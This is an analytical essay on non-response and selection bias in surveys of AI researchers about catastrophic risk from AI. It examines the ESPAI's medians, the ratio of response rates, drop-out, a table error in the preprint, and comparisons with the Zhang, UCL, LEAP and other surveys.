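The limit of 1.37 in the first row is low. With an overall response rate of 15%, it corresponds to 17.3% of worried researchers responding and 12.7% of the others. A higher ratio would mean that most of the people invited put the chance of an "extremely bad" outcome below 5%. The limit may be even lower for the extinction questions. AI Impacts says that the 45th percentile of the three versions combined is still 5%, so at least 55% of respondents gave 5% or more, and the limit is at least 1.22.

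However, the median would not fall far. If k is 3 for the extinction questions and everyone who puts the risk below 5% is equally likely to respond, the true median would be at about the respondents' 32nd percentile. Grace and colleagues report that the middle half of the answers to the general question spans 19 percentage points, which would fit quartiles of 1% and 20%. Even with strong selection, the true median would probably be between 1% and 5%. It could be lower if people who put the risk at zero respond less often than those who put it at 2% or 3%.

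The mean falls more steadily. If the 53% of respondents who gave less than 10% on the general question averaged 2%, the other 47% must have averaged about 32% to produce the published mean of 16.2%. The mean for everyone invited would then be about 13% if k were 1.5, 11% if k were 2, and 9% if k were 3.

### The doubled median in 2024

The median answer to the general extinction question doubled from 5% to 10%, but the share of respondents giving at least 10% rose only from 47% to 51%. The 2024 median stays at 10% only if worried researchers were no more than 1.04 times as likely to respond as other researchers. At an overall response rate of 10%, that means response rates of about 10.2% for worried researchers and 9.8% for the others, a gap too small for any survey team to rule out.

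The 2023 median was almost as close to the dividing line, but on the other side. If researchers who put the risk at 10% or more had been slightly less likely to respond than their colleagues (k below 0.89), the true median that year would have been 10%.

Selection could also have changed between the rounds. If no researcher had changed their mind, the response rate of worried researchers relative to the rest (k) would have had to grow by about 17%, for example from 1.2 to 1.4, to raise the share from 47% to 51%. That is quite possible, given the lower response rate and the better-known survey. Random error alone could also produce a gap of around four points if about half of the 1,580 respondents saw the general question, as in 2023. The doubling of the median is therefore weak evidence that the field became more worried, even though the published figure is correct for the people who answered.

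### A dispute over the size of k

After the 2023 preprint came out, the critic who had suggested surveying fewer people and paying each of them more argued online with the survey's defenders about how large the bias might be. The critic thought many AI researchers were not very concerned about the technology's risks, and that these researchers would have been less likely to open the survey and would have answered it differently. Respondents were also more likely to know the earlier surveys, and were probably younger, less well paid and more often in academia. The critic pointed out that some leading medical journals ask for response rates above 60% or 65%.

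One defender asked the critic to put a number on the bias. His example was the roughly 40% of respondents who gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or a similar outcome. He estimated that if worried researchers were three times as likely to respond, the true figure would be about 20%. (The formula gives 18%.) He accepted that this would be a significant revision but thought it comparable to other sources of error in the survey. That is reasonable, since the share giving at least 10% varied from 38% to 51% with the wording of the four questions about extremely bad outcomes. Selection bias would produce a difference of that size if worried researchers were about 1.7 times as likely to respond.

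The defender considered a k of 3 implausible and said that even 2 would surprise him. The invitation described the survey as about progress in AI, so he saw no obvious way for opinions about risk to affect participation so strongly. He noted that payment gives people a reason to answer that is unrelated to their opinions. The largest demographic differences he saw in the paper, such as the one between academia and industry, were about 1.5-fold. He expected selection by opinion to be about as strong and to act in either direction, so a published 40% might really be 30% or 50%.

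He also argued that opinions about risk alone were unlikely to double a person's chance of responding. If they could, many other traits should be able to do so too, and they could not all have such large effects at once. Statisticians call this the piranha problem, because many piranhas cannot share a tank without eating one another.

This last argument is weaker than it looks, because when few people respond, even a weak link between opinion and participation produces a large k. In the defender's example, with 40% of respondents worried and a 15% response rate, a k of 2 requires a correlation of only about 0.15 between being worried and responding, where 0 means no link and 1 means a perfect one. A k of 1.5 requires 0.08, and a k of 3 requires 0.24. Correlations of 0.1 or 0.2 between what people think and what they do are common. The response rates of industry researchers and everyone else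 may also have differed by a factor of nearly two.

The argument from the invitation is better. Workplace affects how much spare time people have and what $50 is worth to them, whereas an opinion about extinction affects participation only among people who suspect that the survey will ask about it. So k for opinion could easily be smaller than k for workplace. But the defender's figure of 1.5 is above the limit of 1.37. If selection toward concern is as strong as he considered normal, the true median for an "extremely bad" outcome is at about the respondents' 40th percentile, which is below 5%.

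The critic's case is incomplete in a different way, because a journal's minimum response rate has no bearing on whether worried researchers are 1.1 or 3 times as likely to answer. The critic's more direct evidence came from conversations with two computer science professors, one of whom thought the results did not match the level of concern among friends and colleagues. Katja Grace asked why such an impression should be less biased than a survey. It is probably no less biased, because people choose their friends and tend to discuss risk with those who share their view of it. The defender's own impression was that academic opinion broadly matched the survey.

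Neither side had an estimate of k, and the defender said he knew of no literature that gave one. The survey itself provides some clues.

### People who opened the survey and left

If researchers avoid the survey because they dislike questions about catastrophe, some would likely open it, see what it contains and leave. In 2023, 3,270 people opened the questionnaire and 492 (15%) answered nothing. AI Impacts argues that few of these people can have left because the survey mentioned extinction. They could see at most three pages before the software required an answer, and only the third page mentioned extinction.

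Suppose all 492 people who left had answered the question about the effects of HLMI. The share giving at least a 5% chance to an "extremely bad" outcome would have fallen below one half only if no more than about 35 of them were worried. At least 93% of the people who left would therefore have had to be unworried, compared with 42% of those who stayed. That would be possible only if nearly everyone left because of their views on risk. Some surely left because they were busy, or because they opened the link out of curiosity and never meant to answer.

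This is good evidence that the questionnaire itself didn't drive away many sceptics. But the 492 people who left after opening it are only 3% of the non-respondents. The other 15,189 never opened it, so if their opinions influenced their decision, they were reacting to the email or to what they already knew about the survey. The number who left after opening the questionnaire doesn't show how many people decided not to open it because of their opinions.

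### Drop-out and skipped questions

Few respondents quit the 2023 survey partway through or skipped questions. The most frequently skipped ordinary question was about when AI will be able to do the work of AI researchers, and 90% of those who saw it answered. Nearly all respondents saw one of the three versions of the extinction question, and 95% of all respondents answered one.

In the worst case AI Impacts calculated, the 5% who left early were the least worried respondents, and another 5%, the least worried of those remaining, skipped the extinction question. The true median among people who started the survey would then be the answer now at the 45th percentile, which is still 5%. Item non-response therefore cannot explain the 2023 median.

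AI Impacts argues more broadly that low drop-out means few people stayed away because they anticipated the topic. This seems right for recipients who did not know the topic in advance. The argument is weaker for those who recognised the survey and declined, because they never started it and so could not have dropped out.

The $50 reward also gave respondents a reason to finish, especially since the extinction questions came at the end. By then, about half of respondents had answered questions on everyday risks such as misinformation and inequality, so the survey would not have looked devoted to extinction. Sceptics who found the subject silly could enter 0% and continue.

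The argument from low drop-out is much weaker for the 2022 survey, because only 536 of 738 respondents (73%) finished. Of the 559 who answered the question about the effects of HLMI, 48% gave an "extremely bad" outcome at least a 10% chance. If the 179 people who did not answer would all have given lower probabilities, the share among everyone who started would have been 36%, and the median would have been at the 34th percentile of the published answers, between 0% and 5%.

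The 2023 results offer a rough test, because far more respondents finished the survey that year. If unworried respondents had been quitting partway through in 2022, the risk figures should have fallen in 2023. The share giving at least a 10% chance to an "extremely bad" outcome did fall, to 38%, close to the worst-case figure of 36% for 2022. The drop fits this explanation, although the list of venues had also changed and opinions may have changed too.

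The answers to the extinction questions point the other way, and they should be the better test because those questions came near the end, when people who drop out are most likely to be gone. If the 27% who did not finish in 2022 would all have put the risk at zero, the mean on the general question should have fallen from 15.7% to about 12% in 2023, when nearly everyone finished. It was 16.2%. The 2022 figure is based on only 149 answers, but chance would not easily produce a difference that large. So the people who dropped out in 2022 were probably not mainly unworried, unless the field became considerably more worried between the two surveys.

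### Respondents with a particular interest in AI risk

Researchers who work on reducing extinction risk, or who follow the subject closely, are the most likely to seek out the survey. AI Impacts accepts that they are probably over-represented but argues there are too few of them to matter. It asked respondents how much thought they had given to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Only 10.3% chose the top answer, "a great deal", which the questionnaire illustrated with the example of having had a particular interest in the subject.

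Suppose that every respondent with a special interest in the subject gave an "extremely bad" outcome at least a 5% chance. Removing them all would lower the share of respondents giving at least 5% from 57.8% to 53%, and the median would stay at or above 5%. This is harsher than any realistic correction, since some of these people belong in the sample and some presumably think the risk is negligible. Their participation therefore can't be the sole reason for the 5% median on that question.

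Grace and colleagues also take the 10.3% as evidence that not many respondents regard the future of AI as an ideological issue. The figure only partly supports this, because people can have firm opinions on AI without having studied it, and the next answer down, "a lot", describes someone who has thought enough to have their own views.

Respondents' other answers are more convincing on this point. In 2023, 55% of the 671 people who were asked thought that concerns about future risks from AI were due to misunderstandings of AI research "to a large extent" or "almost entirely". Only 16% answered "not much" or "hardly at all". Asked what pace of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 38% chose a faster pace than the current one and 35% chose a slower one. A sample full of campaigners against AI risk would not have answered like this. Many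 people sceptical of public alarm about AI clearly took part, and a majority of respondents still gave a very bad outcome at least a 5% chance.

These answers can't show whether sceptics are under-represented, since perhaps 70% of everyone invited would blame misunderstandings, rather than 55%. But the answers do make a very large k less likely. If selection for concern were strong, few respondents would be such sceptics unless sceptics were an overwhelming majority of the field.

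### Researchers who had thought little about the subject

For its strongest argument, AI Impacts uses the same question about past thought to pick out respondents who had given the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines "very little" or "a little" thought. The questionnaire's example of "very little" was being unable to remember thinking about the subject, and its example of "a little" was that the subject had come up in conversation a few times. These respondents' median answer on the extinction questions was 5%, the same as for respondents as a whole. The median was 9% among those who had thought about the subject "a lot" or "a great deal".

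Someone who has barely thought about a subject is unlikely to spend 15 minutes on a survey because of it. Such people are also less likely to know of AI Impacts or to have read about its earlier results. AI Impacts concludes that highly concerned people did not cause the 5% median, because the median would be the same without them.

The preprint by Grace and colleagues contains a mistake that we need to resolve before relying on this comparison. An appendix table showing the share of each group that put more than a 10% chance on extreme outcomes of HLMI is inconsistent with the next table, which gives the medians for the same question.

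| Outcome of HLMI | Amount of thought | Share giving more than 10% | Reported median | Compatible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | Less | 68% | 10% | No |
| Extremely good | More | 41% | 15% | No |
| Extremely bad | Less | 34% | 5% | Yes |
| Extremely bad | More | 71% | 5% | No |

If 71% of a group gives more than 10%, the group's median must be above 10%, not 5%. Swapping the two groups' percentages would fix the rows for extremely good outcomes but not those for extremely bad ones, where the 71% figure would still be paired with a median of 5%.

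The percentages also conflict with the overall result. According to the same table, 621 respondents had thought little about the subject and 1,113 had thought a lot. If 34% of the first group and 71% of the second gave an "extremely bad" outcome a chance of more than 10%, that is about 1,000 people. In the whole survey, only about 1,020 people gave it 10% or more. That would leave about 20 of the roughly 970 people who had given the subject a moderate amount of thought, or 2%, far below both other groups. The percentages, the group sizes or both must be wrong.

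The journal version reprints both tables unchanged, so peer review did not catch the error. It is safer to ignore the percentages, including the claim that 71% of those who had thought most about the subject saw more than a 10% risk. The medians of 5% and 9% come from separate questions about extinction, and nothing in the paper contradicts them. But the same team calculated them, so they are worth recalculating from the anonymised answers, which Grace and colleagues have made public.

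If the medians are right, over-representation of people who think a lot about AI's social impacts cannot have produced the overall median of 5%. The median among people who have thought little about the subject is also 5%, and any mixture of groups with medians of at least 5% has a median of at least 5%. AI Impacts does not report a median for people who had given the subject a moderate amount of thought, but it would be odd if theirs were lower than in both of the other groups. Selection by amount of thought can still inflate the mean and the share of people giving high estimates.

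The test does not rule out selection within the group that had thought little about the subject. Suppose that 40% of these researchers are uneasy about new technology and put the risk at 5%, while the other 60% are relaxed and put it at 1%. If 20% of the uneasy researchers respond and 12% of the relaxed ones do, k is only 1.67, but the uneasy make up 53% of the respondents. The group's published median would then be 5%, although its true median is 1%.

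Worry could have affected participation even among researchers who had given AI risk little thought. By October 2023, a researcher could have picked up a general sense of alarm from the news and been more inclined to answer a survey on the future of AI. A colleague who considered the whole discussion a waste of time would also report having given it little thought, and might delete the invitation. However, vague unease seems unlikely to affect participation as strongly as a professional commitment to AI safety. Selection could also run in the opposite direction, because people who are excited about AI may enjoy answering questions about its progress. The subgroup test therefore makes a large k less likely, but k could still plausibly be 1.37 or higher.

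The 5% from people who have hardly considered the question may simply be a default answer. One commentator on the 2023 results suspected that many respondents type 5% to mean "a small chance, I don't know". AI Impacts replies to a similar objection that someone who thought the risk was tiny would more naturally enter 0% or 1%. That is a fair answer about people who have a tiny number in mind, but not about people who have no number in mind. If 5% is a common default, non-respondents who had thought little about the subject would probably have given it too. The published median would then be fairly representative of researchers' answers, but weaker evidence of what they believe. The defender in the online dispute thought this lack of reflection was a much bigger problem for interpreting the survey than non-response.

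AI Impacts could make the subgroup test more informative by publishing the share of this group that gave at least 5%, as well as the median. A median of 5% shows only that this share is at least half. If the share is 52%, worried researchers in the group would have to be only 1.08 times as likely to respond as the others (k = 1.08) to bring the true median below 5%. If it is 65%, they would have to be 1.86 times as likely, which is much harder to believe of people who can barely remember thinking about the subject.

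## Do surveys that recruit differently give different answers?

The ESPAI has data only from people who responded, so it cannot show directly how much more readily worried researchers respond than others. Surveys by other teams could help test this. If one used a different list, a different invitation and no $50 reward, but asked the ESPAI's questions and got much lower answers, selection bias would be an obvious possible explanation. Two of the lower-looking figures that other teams have published do not provide this comparison. The median of 2% comes from a survey with a very similar list and response rate, and the finding that only 3% of researchers worry most about existential risk comes from a different question.

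### A similar list and almost the same question

The closest match to the ESPAI is the 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues. They contacted all 2,652 authors who had published at NeurIPS or ICML in 2018, and 524 (20%) responded. The 2016 ESPAI recruited from the same two conferences and had a 21% response rate. The 2019 questionnaire also covered AI ethics, governance and researchers' views on immigration, so catastrophe was a small part of it.

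Respondents divided 100% probability among the same five long-run outcomes of HLMI as in the ESPAI. The median probability of an "extremely bad" outcome was 2% and the mean was 7%, compared with 5% and 9% in 2016.

Recruitment is an unlikely reason for the fall, because the lists and response rates were so similar. But the definition of HLMI had changed. The old definition described machines that can do every task. Most respondents in 2019 instead imagined machines that do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them, and they may have found such machines less dangerous. Zhang and colleagues kept the old definition for the 2016 respondents they contacted again, and the two groups' overall ratings of HLMI's impact did not differ significantly. But at most 84 people saw the old definition, so the comparison could easily have missed a real effect.

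Chance could also explain the shift. If the answers had a standard deviation of 15 points and about 350 people answered in each year, random error alone could move the mean by two points. Zhang and colleagues also combined each person's five probabilities into a score from −2 (extremely bad) to 2 (extremely good). The average score rose from 0.52 in 2016 to 0.59 in 2019, but the change was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.08). The median exaggerates the shift. Because people tend to enter round numbers, it can drop from 5% to 2% when a few per cent of respondents move from one side of the middle to the other.

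The 2019 survey also had much more item non-response. Only 373 of the 608 respondents in the new and recontacted groups (61%) answered the question about HLMI's effects, compared with 97% in the 2023 ESPAI. A technical error left some questions out of part of the 2019 sample's questionnaires, which may account for some of the gap. If 45% of the 373 who answered gave an "extremely bad" outcome at least a 5% chance, and 58% of the other 235 would have done so, the median for all 608 would have been 5%. If the people who didn't answer were less worried than those who did, even 2% is too high.

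Four-fifths of the researchers contacted in 2019 didn't respond, and nothing suggests that those who did were a better sample than the ESPAI's respondents in 2023. Fewer than half of the 2019 respondents gave 5% or more, compared with 57.8% in 2023. If the 2019 result was accurate and opinion did not change in between, researchers who would give 5% or more must have been more than 1.37 times as likely as others to answer in 2023. Four surveys used this question between 2016 and 2023. In order of date, their response rates were 21%, 20%, 17% and 15%, and their medians were 5%, 2%, 5% and 5%, so the median did not rise steadily as the response rate fell.

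### Asking what is plausible, or what worries people most

Other teams have avoided asking for probabilities. In 2022, Michael and colleagues surveyed researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language, for *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* They asked about several controversies in the field, including industry influence and ethics. The survey drew 327 participants from a target population of 6,323 published researchers (5%). Of those participants, 36% found it plausible that AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war.

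It is hard to say whether these language researchers were more or less worried than the ESPAI's respondents, because that depends on how likely a catastrophe must be before they call it plausible. In the 2023 ESPAI, 38% gave an "extremely bad" outcome at least a 10% chance. If the language researchers call a 10% risk plausible but not a 5% risk, the two groups look about equally worried. If they would call even a 1% risk plausible, most of them put the risk below 1% and were far less worried. They were also asked about a catastrophe on the scale of nuclear war, which needn't threaten humanity's survival. That should make agreement easier, but the question's limit of one century should make it harder.

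The largest survey to recruit differently comes from University College London (UCL). In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) started with 43,325 papers posted on the preprint site arXiv between January 2020 and February 2024 in four AI-related categories. They identified 165,226 authors and emailed 99,516 of them, chosen at random. They sent two reminders, paid respondents nothing and kept the survey open for a month from 20 June 2024.

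This list is about five times as long as the ESPAI's and much broader. It includes scientists from other fields who apply AI tools, as well as social scientists who study AI. The sample was 18% women, and 77% of respondents worked in universities or research organisations. By country, 25% worked in the United States, 11% in the United Kingdom and 8% in China. Researchers in Britain may be more willing to open an email from a London university, which may partly explain the British share.

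O'Donovan's team asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" They sorted the 3,718 written answers by hand into 51 categories, with up to three per answer. The most common worries were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%), while existential risk accounted for 3.4%. On a separate question, only 9% of respondents thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits.

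### The dispute over the UCL survey's methods

The UCL team first published its results in March 2025 as *Visions, values, voices*, a report from the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation. In its FAQ, AI Impacts called the methodology worse than the ESPAI's in most relevant ways. It cited a 4% response rate, no reported efforts to reduce or measure non-response bias, an unclear basis for choosing whom to survey, and the apparent exclusion of 20% of completed surveys. Katja Grace wrote the FAQ and leads the ESPAI, so these criticisms need checking against the UCL team's own account.

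The 4% is the share of invited people whose answers O'Donovan and colleagues analysed. They report a response rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the survey.

| Share of those emailed | UCL survey, 2024 | ESPAI, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Opened or started the questionnaire | 7.6% (7,595) | 18% (3,270) |
| Reached the end | 5.3% (5,318) | 14% |
| Counted in the results | 4.3% (4,260) | 15% (2,778) |

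On a like-for-like basis, participation in the ESPAI was two to four times as high as in the UCL survey. Part of the gap arises because the ESPAI's percentages exclude addresses that failed, while the UCL percentages apparently include them. Some of the UCL addresses came from papers more than four years old. If a fifth of the UCL addresses were dead, the completion rate among the rest would be 6.7%, still less than half of the ESPAI's. O'Donovan and colleagues point out that another survey of AI scientists, by Bao and colleagues, had a rate of 8%.

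AI Impacts is right that the UCL team didn't measure non-response bias. The UCL team's 2026 paper doesn't compare respondents with people who ignored the email. The team accepts that there was probably some self-selection, since people who like answering such questions are unlikely to represent the field perfectly. They did send two reminders to get more responses.

The complaint about transparency mostly no longer applies, at least to the 2026 paper, which states the categories, the dates and the random draw, and explains the exclusions. O'Donovan and colleagues kept only completed surveys in which the respondent had ticked "yes" on the consent form, which evidently removed 1,058 of the 5,318. It is strange that so many people would finish a survey without ticking that box, but research ethics requires dropping them. The exclusions probably had little effect on the main result. If 10% of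 the excluded people had named existential risk, the overall figure would have been 4.7%.

O'Donovan and colleagues have not answered these points in detail. In a footnote to the 2026 paper, they only call Grace's FAQ "an interesting response" on both surveys' methodological choices. Their criticism of the ESPAI is about its questions, which they say treat researchers as forecasters with privileged knowledge and make them put a number on the chance of extinction, leaving no room for other ways of thinking about risk. They add that the organisation behind the survey focuses on existential risk.

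They have a point about framing, since people asked about extinction will discuss that danger rather than others. But their claim that the ESPAI sheds very little light on disagreement among researchers goes too far, since the survey's published answers range from zero to very high probabilities. They also have their own viewpoint, and recommend that policymakers attend to present social risks "rather than speculating on future potential risks".

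Self-selection could have lowered the UCL figure. Suppose researchers whose greatest worry is extinction saw little point in a survey about AI and society, and were half as likely as others to answer. By the formula from the previous section, their true share would then be 6.6% instead of 3.4%. If they were a quarter as likely, it would be 12%. In either case, the finding that few researchers name extinction as their greatest worry would still hold.

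### A standing panel and a hand-picked sample

Organisers can recruit a panel once and question it repeatedly, instead of emailing thousands of strangers each time. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) began in mid-2025 and answers a new set of questions every month. Its organisers chose members for their standing in computer science, the AI industry, economics or AI policy. They also recruited superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions in forecasting tournaments. Of the 339 experts on the panel in its early months, 119 worked in AI policy and 68 were economists, so the panel covers a wider group than machine-learning researchers.

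A panel lets organisers concentrate their money on a few hundred people instead of offering $50 to almost 20,000. It can also separate a change of opinion from a change in who answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers of 264 experts and superforecasters who completed both the first wave and the eighth, in April and May 2026. On a ten-point scale of how much a technology changes society, the experts among them raised their average forecast for AI from 7.86 to 8.06. Since the same people answered both times, a change in who answered can't explain the rise. The ESPAI has no such published comparison for the doubling of its median in 2024.

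Panels have selection problems too. Of the roughly 400 experts and superforecasters on the early panel, 264 answered both waves, so about a third missed at least one. The organisers can check whether those who missed a wave had answered differently earlier, which AI Impacts cannot do for people who have never taken its survey. But they can't know the opinions of experts who declined to join. Monthly questions may also make panel members less representative by leading them to think about AI far more than their colleagues do.

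The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of LEAP's eighth wave gives no probability of an AI catastrophe to compare with the ESPAI's 5%. The nearest result is that 57.5% of experts expected AI to have a somewhat or very positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. The average expert also gave an 11% chance that by 2040 AI would matter as much as the rise of humans, but that forecast is only about the size of the change, which could be very good or very bad.

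Field and colleagues interviewed a smaller, deliberately chosen sample. They invited 182 people and interviewed 25. That 14% is almost the ESPAI's response rate, but the list of invitees was very different. Seven participants came from literature searches for terms such as "intelligence explosion", eight from conference workshops on related topics, and ten through professional contacts or recommendations from people already interviewed. Some of the contacts dated from a training programme in AI alignment, whose members are more likely than most researchers to worry about catastrophe.

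Field and colleagues asked participants to suggest people who disagreed with them. This helps to collect a range of arguments, though it doesn't make the numbers representative. Twenty of the 25 participants named automated AI research among the worst risks, but this shows only what people who have studied the subject tend to think.

### What the differences show

| Survey | People approached | Took part | Result closest to catastrophe |
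|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI, 2023 | 18,459 authors at six venues | 15% | Median probability of 5% for extinction or similar disempowerment |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | 2,652 authors at two venues | 20% | Median probability of 2% for an "extremely bad" outcome |
| Michael and colleagues, 2022 | 6,323 language researchers (target population) | 5% | 36% find a catastrophe as bad as nuclear war plausible |
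| O’Donovan and colleagues, 2024 | 99,516 authors of arXiv papers | 7.6% started | 3.4% name existential risk as their main worry |
| LEAP, 2026 | About 400 chosen experts and superforecasters | 264 completed waves 1 and 8 | 57.5% of experts expect a positive effect on the US |
| Field and colleagues, 2025 | 182 chosen researchers | 14% | 20 of 25 name automated AI research among the worst risks |

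The percentages in the last column can't be ranked. The ESPAI's 5% and Zhang's 2% are probabilities given by the middle respondent, while the other figures are shares of people. The populations also differ, ranging from authors at two conferences to economists and policy researchers. Zhang and colleagues' respondents answered three years before ChatGPT's release, and LEAP's latest wave came more than three years after it. Because of these differences, neither a lower nor a higher figure in another survey is evidence about whether worried researchers were more likely to take part in the ESPAI.

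### How wording alone could produce the gap

The ESPAI and the UCL survey seem to contradict each other most sharply, and they are fairly close in time. Yet the same group of researchers could produce both results without any selection. Imagine 1,000 of them, all of whom answer both surveys:

| Number of researchers | Probability of an "extremely bad" outcome | Greatest worry about AI |
|---|---|---|
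| 34 | 50% | Existential risk |
| 544 | 5% to 20% | Misuse, misinformation, jobs and so on |
| 422 | Below 5% | Misuse, misinformation, jobs and so on |

The same 1,000 researchers could produce both results. Suppose 578 of them give an "extremely bad" outcome at least a 5% chance, matching the 57.8% in the 2023 ESPAI, and 34 of those 578 name existential risk as their main worry, matching the 3.4% in the UCL survey. The other 544 can hold both views consistently, because a person can think there is a 10% chance of disaster in the distant future and still worry more about fake news, which is already here.

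Differences in how the surveys categorize risks widen the gap. The ESPAI's extinction questions also cover disempowerment and loss of control, whereas the UCL coders had separate categories for alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%) and human disempowerment (1.0%). Adding these to existential risk gives 10.4%. The true combined share is lower if some answers fell into more than one of these four categories. Overlap was common across the full set of categories, since their percentages add up to about 137%. Karanam, who did most of the coding, notes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the 3% "doesn't tell the full story" because more people worried about controlling or aligning future AI. She still concludes that such fears are a small part of what concerns researchers.

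ESPAI respondents also had to assume that HLMI would exist when they estimated the probability of an "extremely bad" outcome. UCL respondents did not, and 24% of them disagreed that artificial general intelligence, a loosely similar concept, is inevitable. Only about 1% of those who disagreed were worried about existential risk or alignment, compared with 5% of those who thought it inevitable. Someone who doesn't expect such machines to exist has no reason to fear them, but may still give a high probability of an extremely bad outcome when told to assume they will.

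Experiments show that wording can change people's answers even when they are all estimating the same probability. AI Impacts cites a 2023 study by Karger and colleagues in which some respondents saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, before answering in the form "1 in X". They gave extinction probabilities nearly a million times lower than under the usual wording, a difference that would turn 5% into about 1 in 20 million. AI Impacts replies that, as far as Grace knows, researchers have seen this effect only once, and that answers prompted in this way aren't necessarily more accurate. Both points are reasonable, but no plausible amount of self-selection could change a median that much. Researchers can therefore attribute a gap between two surveys to recruitment only if the wording is very similar.

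### A fair comparison

The simplest improvement would be for the two teams to share a question. AI Impacts could ask some of its respondents what one thing worries them most about AI, and the UCL team could classify the answers without knowing which survey they came from. If about 3% named existential risk, the two samples would agree, and the apparent conflict would be due to wording. If 20% did, the gap would have to come from a difference in the list, the date or the recruitment. With 1,300 answers, the margin of error on a figure of 3% would be about one percentage point.

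To isolate the effect of recruitment, a team would have to keep the list, the question and the month the same. It could randomly divide the ESPAI's list between two invitations. One would come from AI Impacts, with its usual $50 and reminders, and the other from a university with no known position on extinction, with two reminders and no payment. Both groups would answer the general extinction question. Detecting a five-point difference between their means would take about 330 answers from each. If 15% answered the first invitation and 5% the second, the team would have to send about 8,800 emails, less than half the number delivered in 2023.

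A large difference would show that recruitment affects the answers, but not which version was closer to the truth. Matching answers would suggest only that the recruitment features that differed had little effect. For example, if sceptics ignore every survey about the future of AI, regardless of who sends it or how much it pays, both samples would overstate the field's concern by about the same amount.
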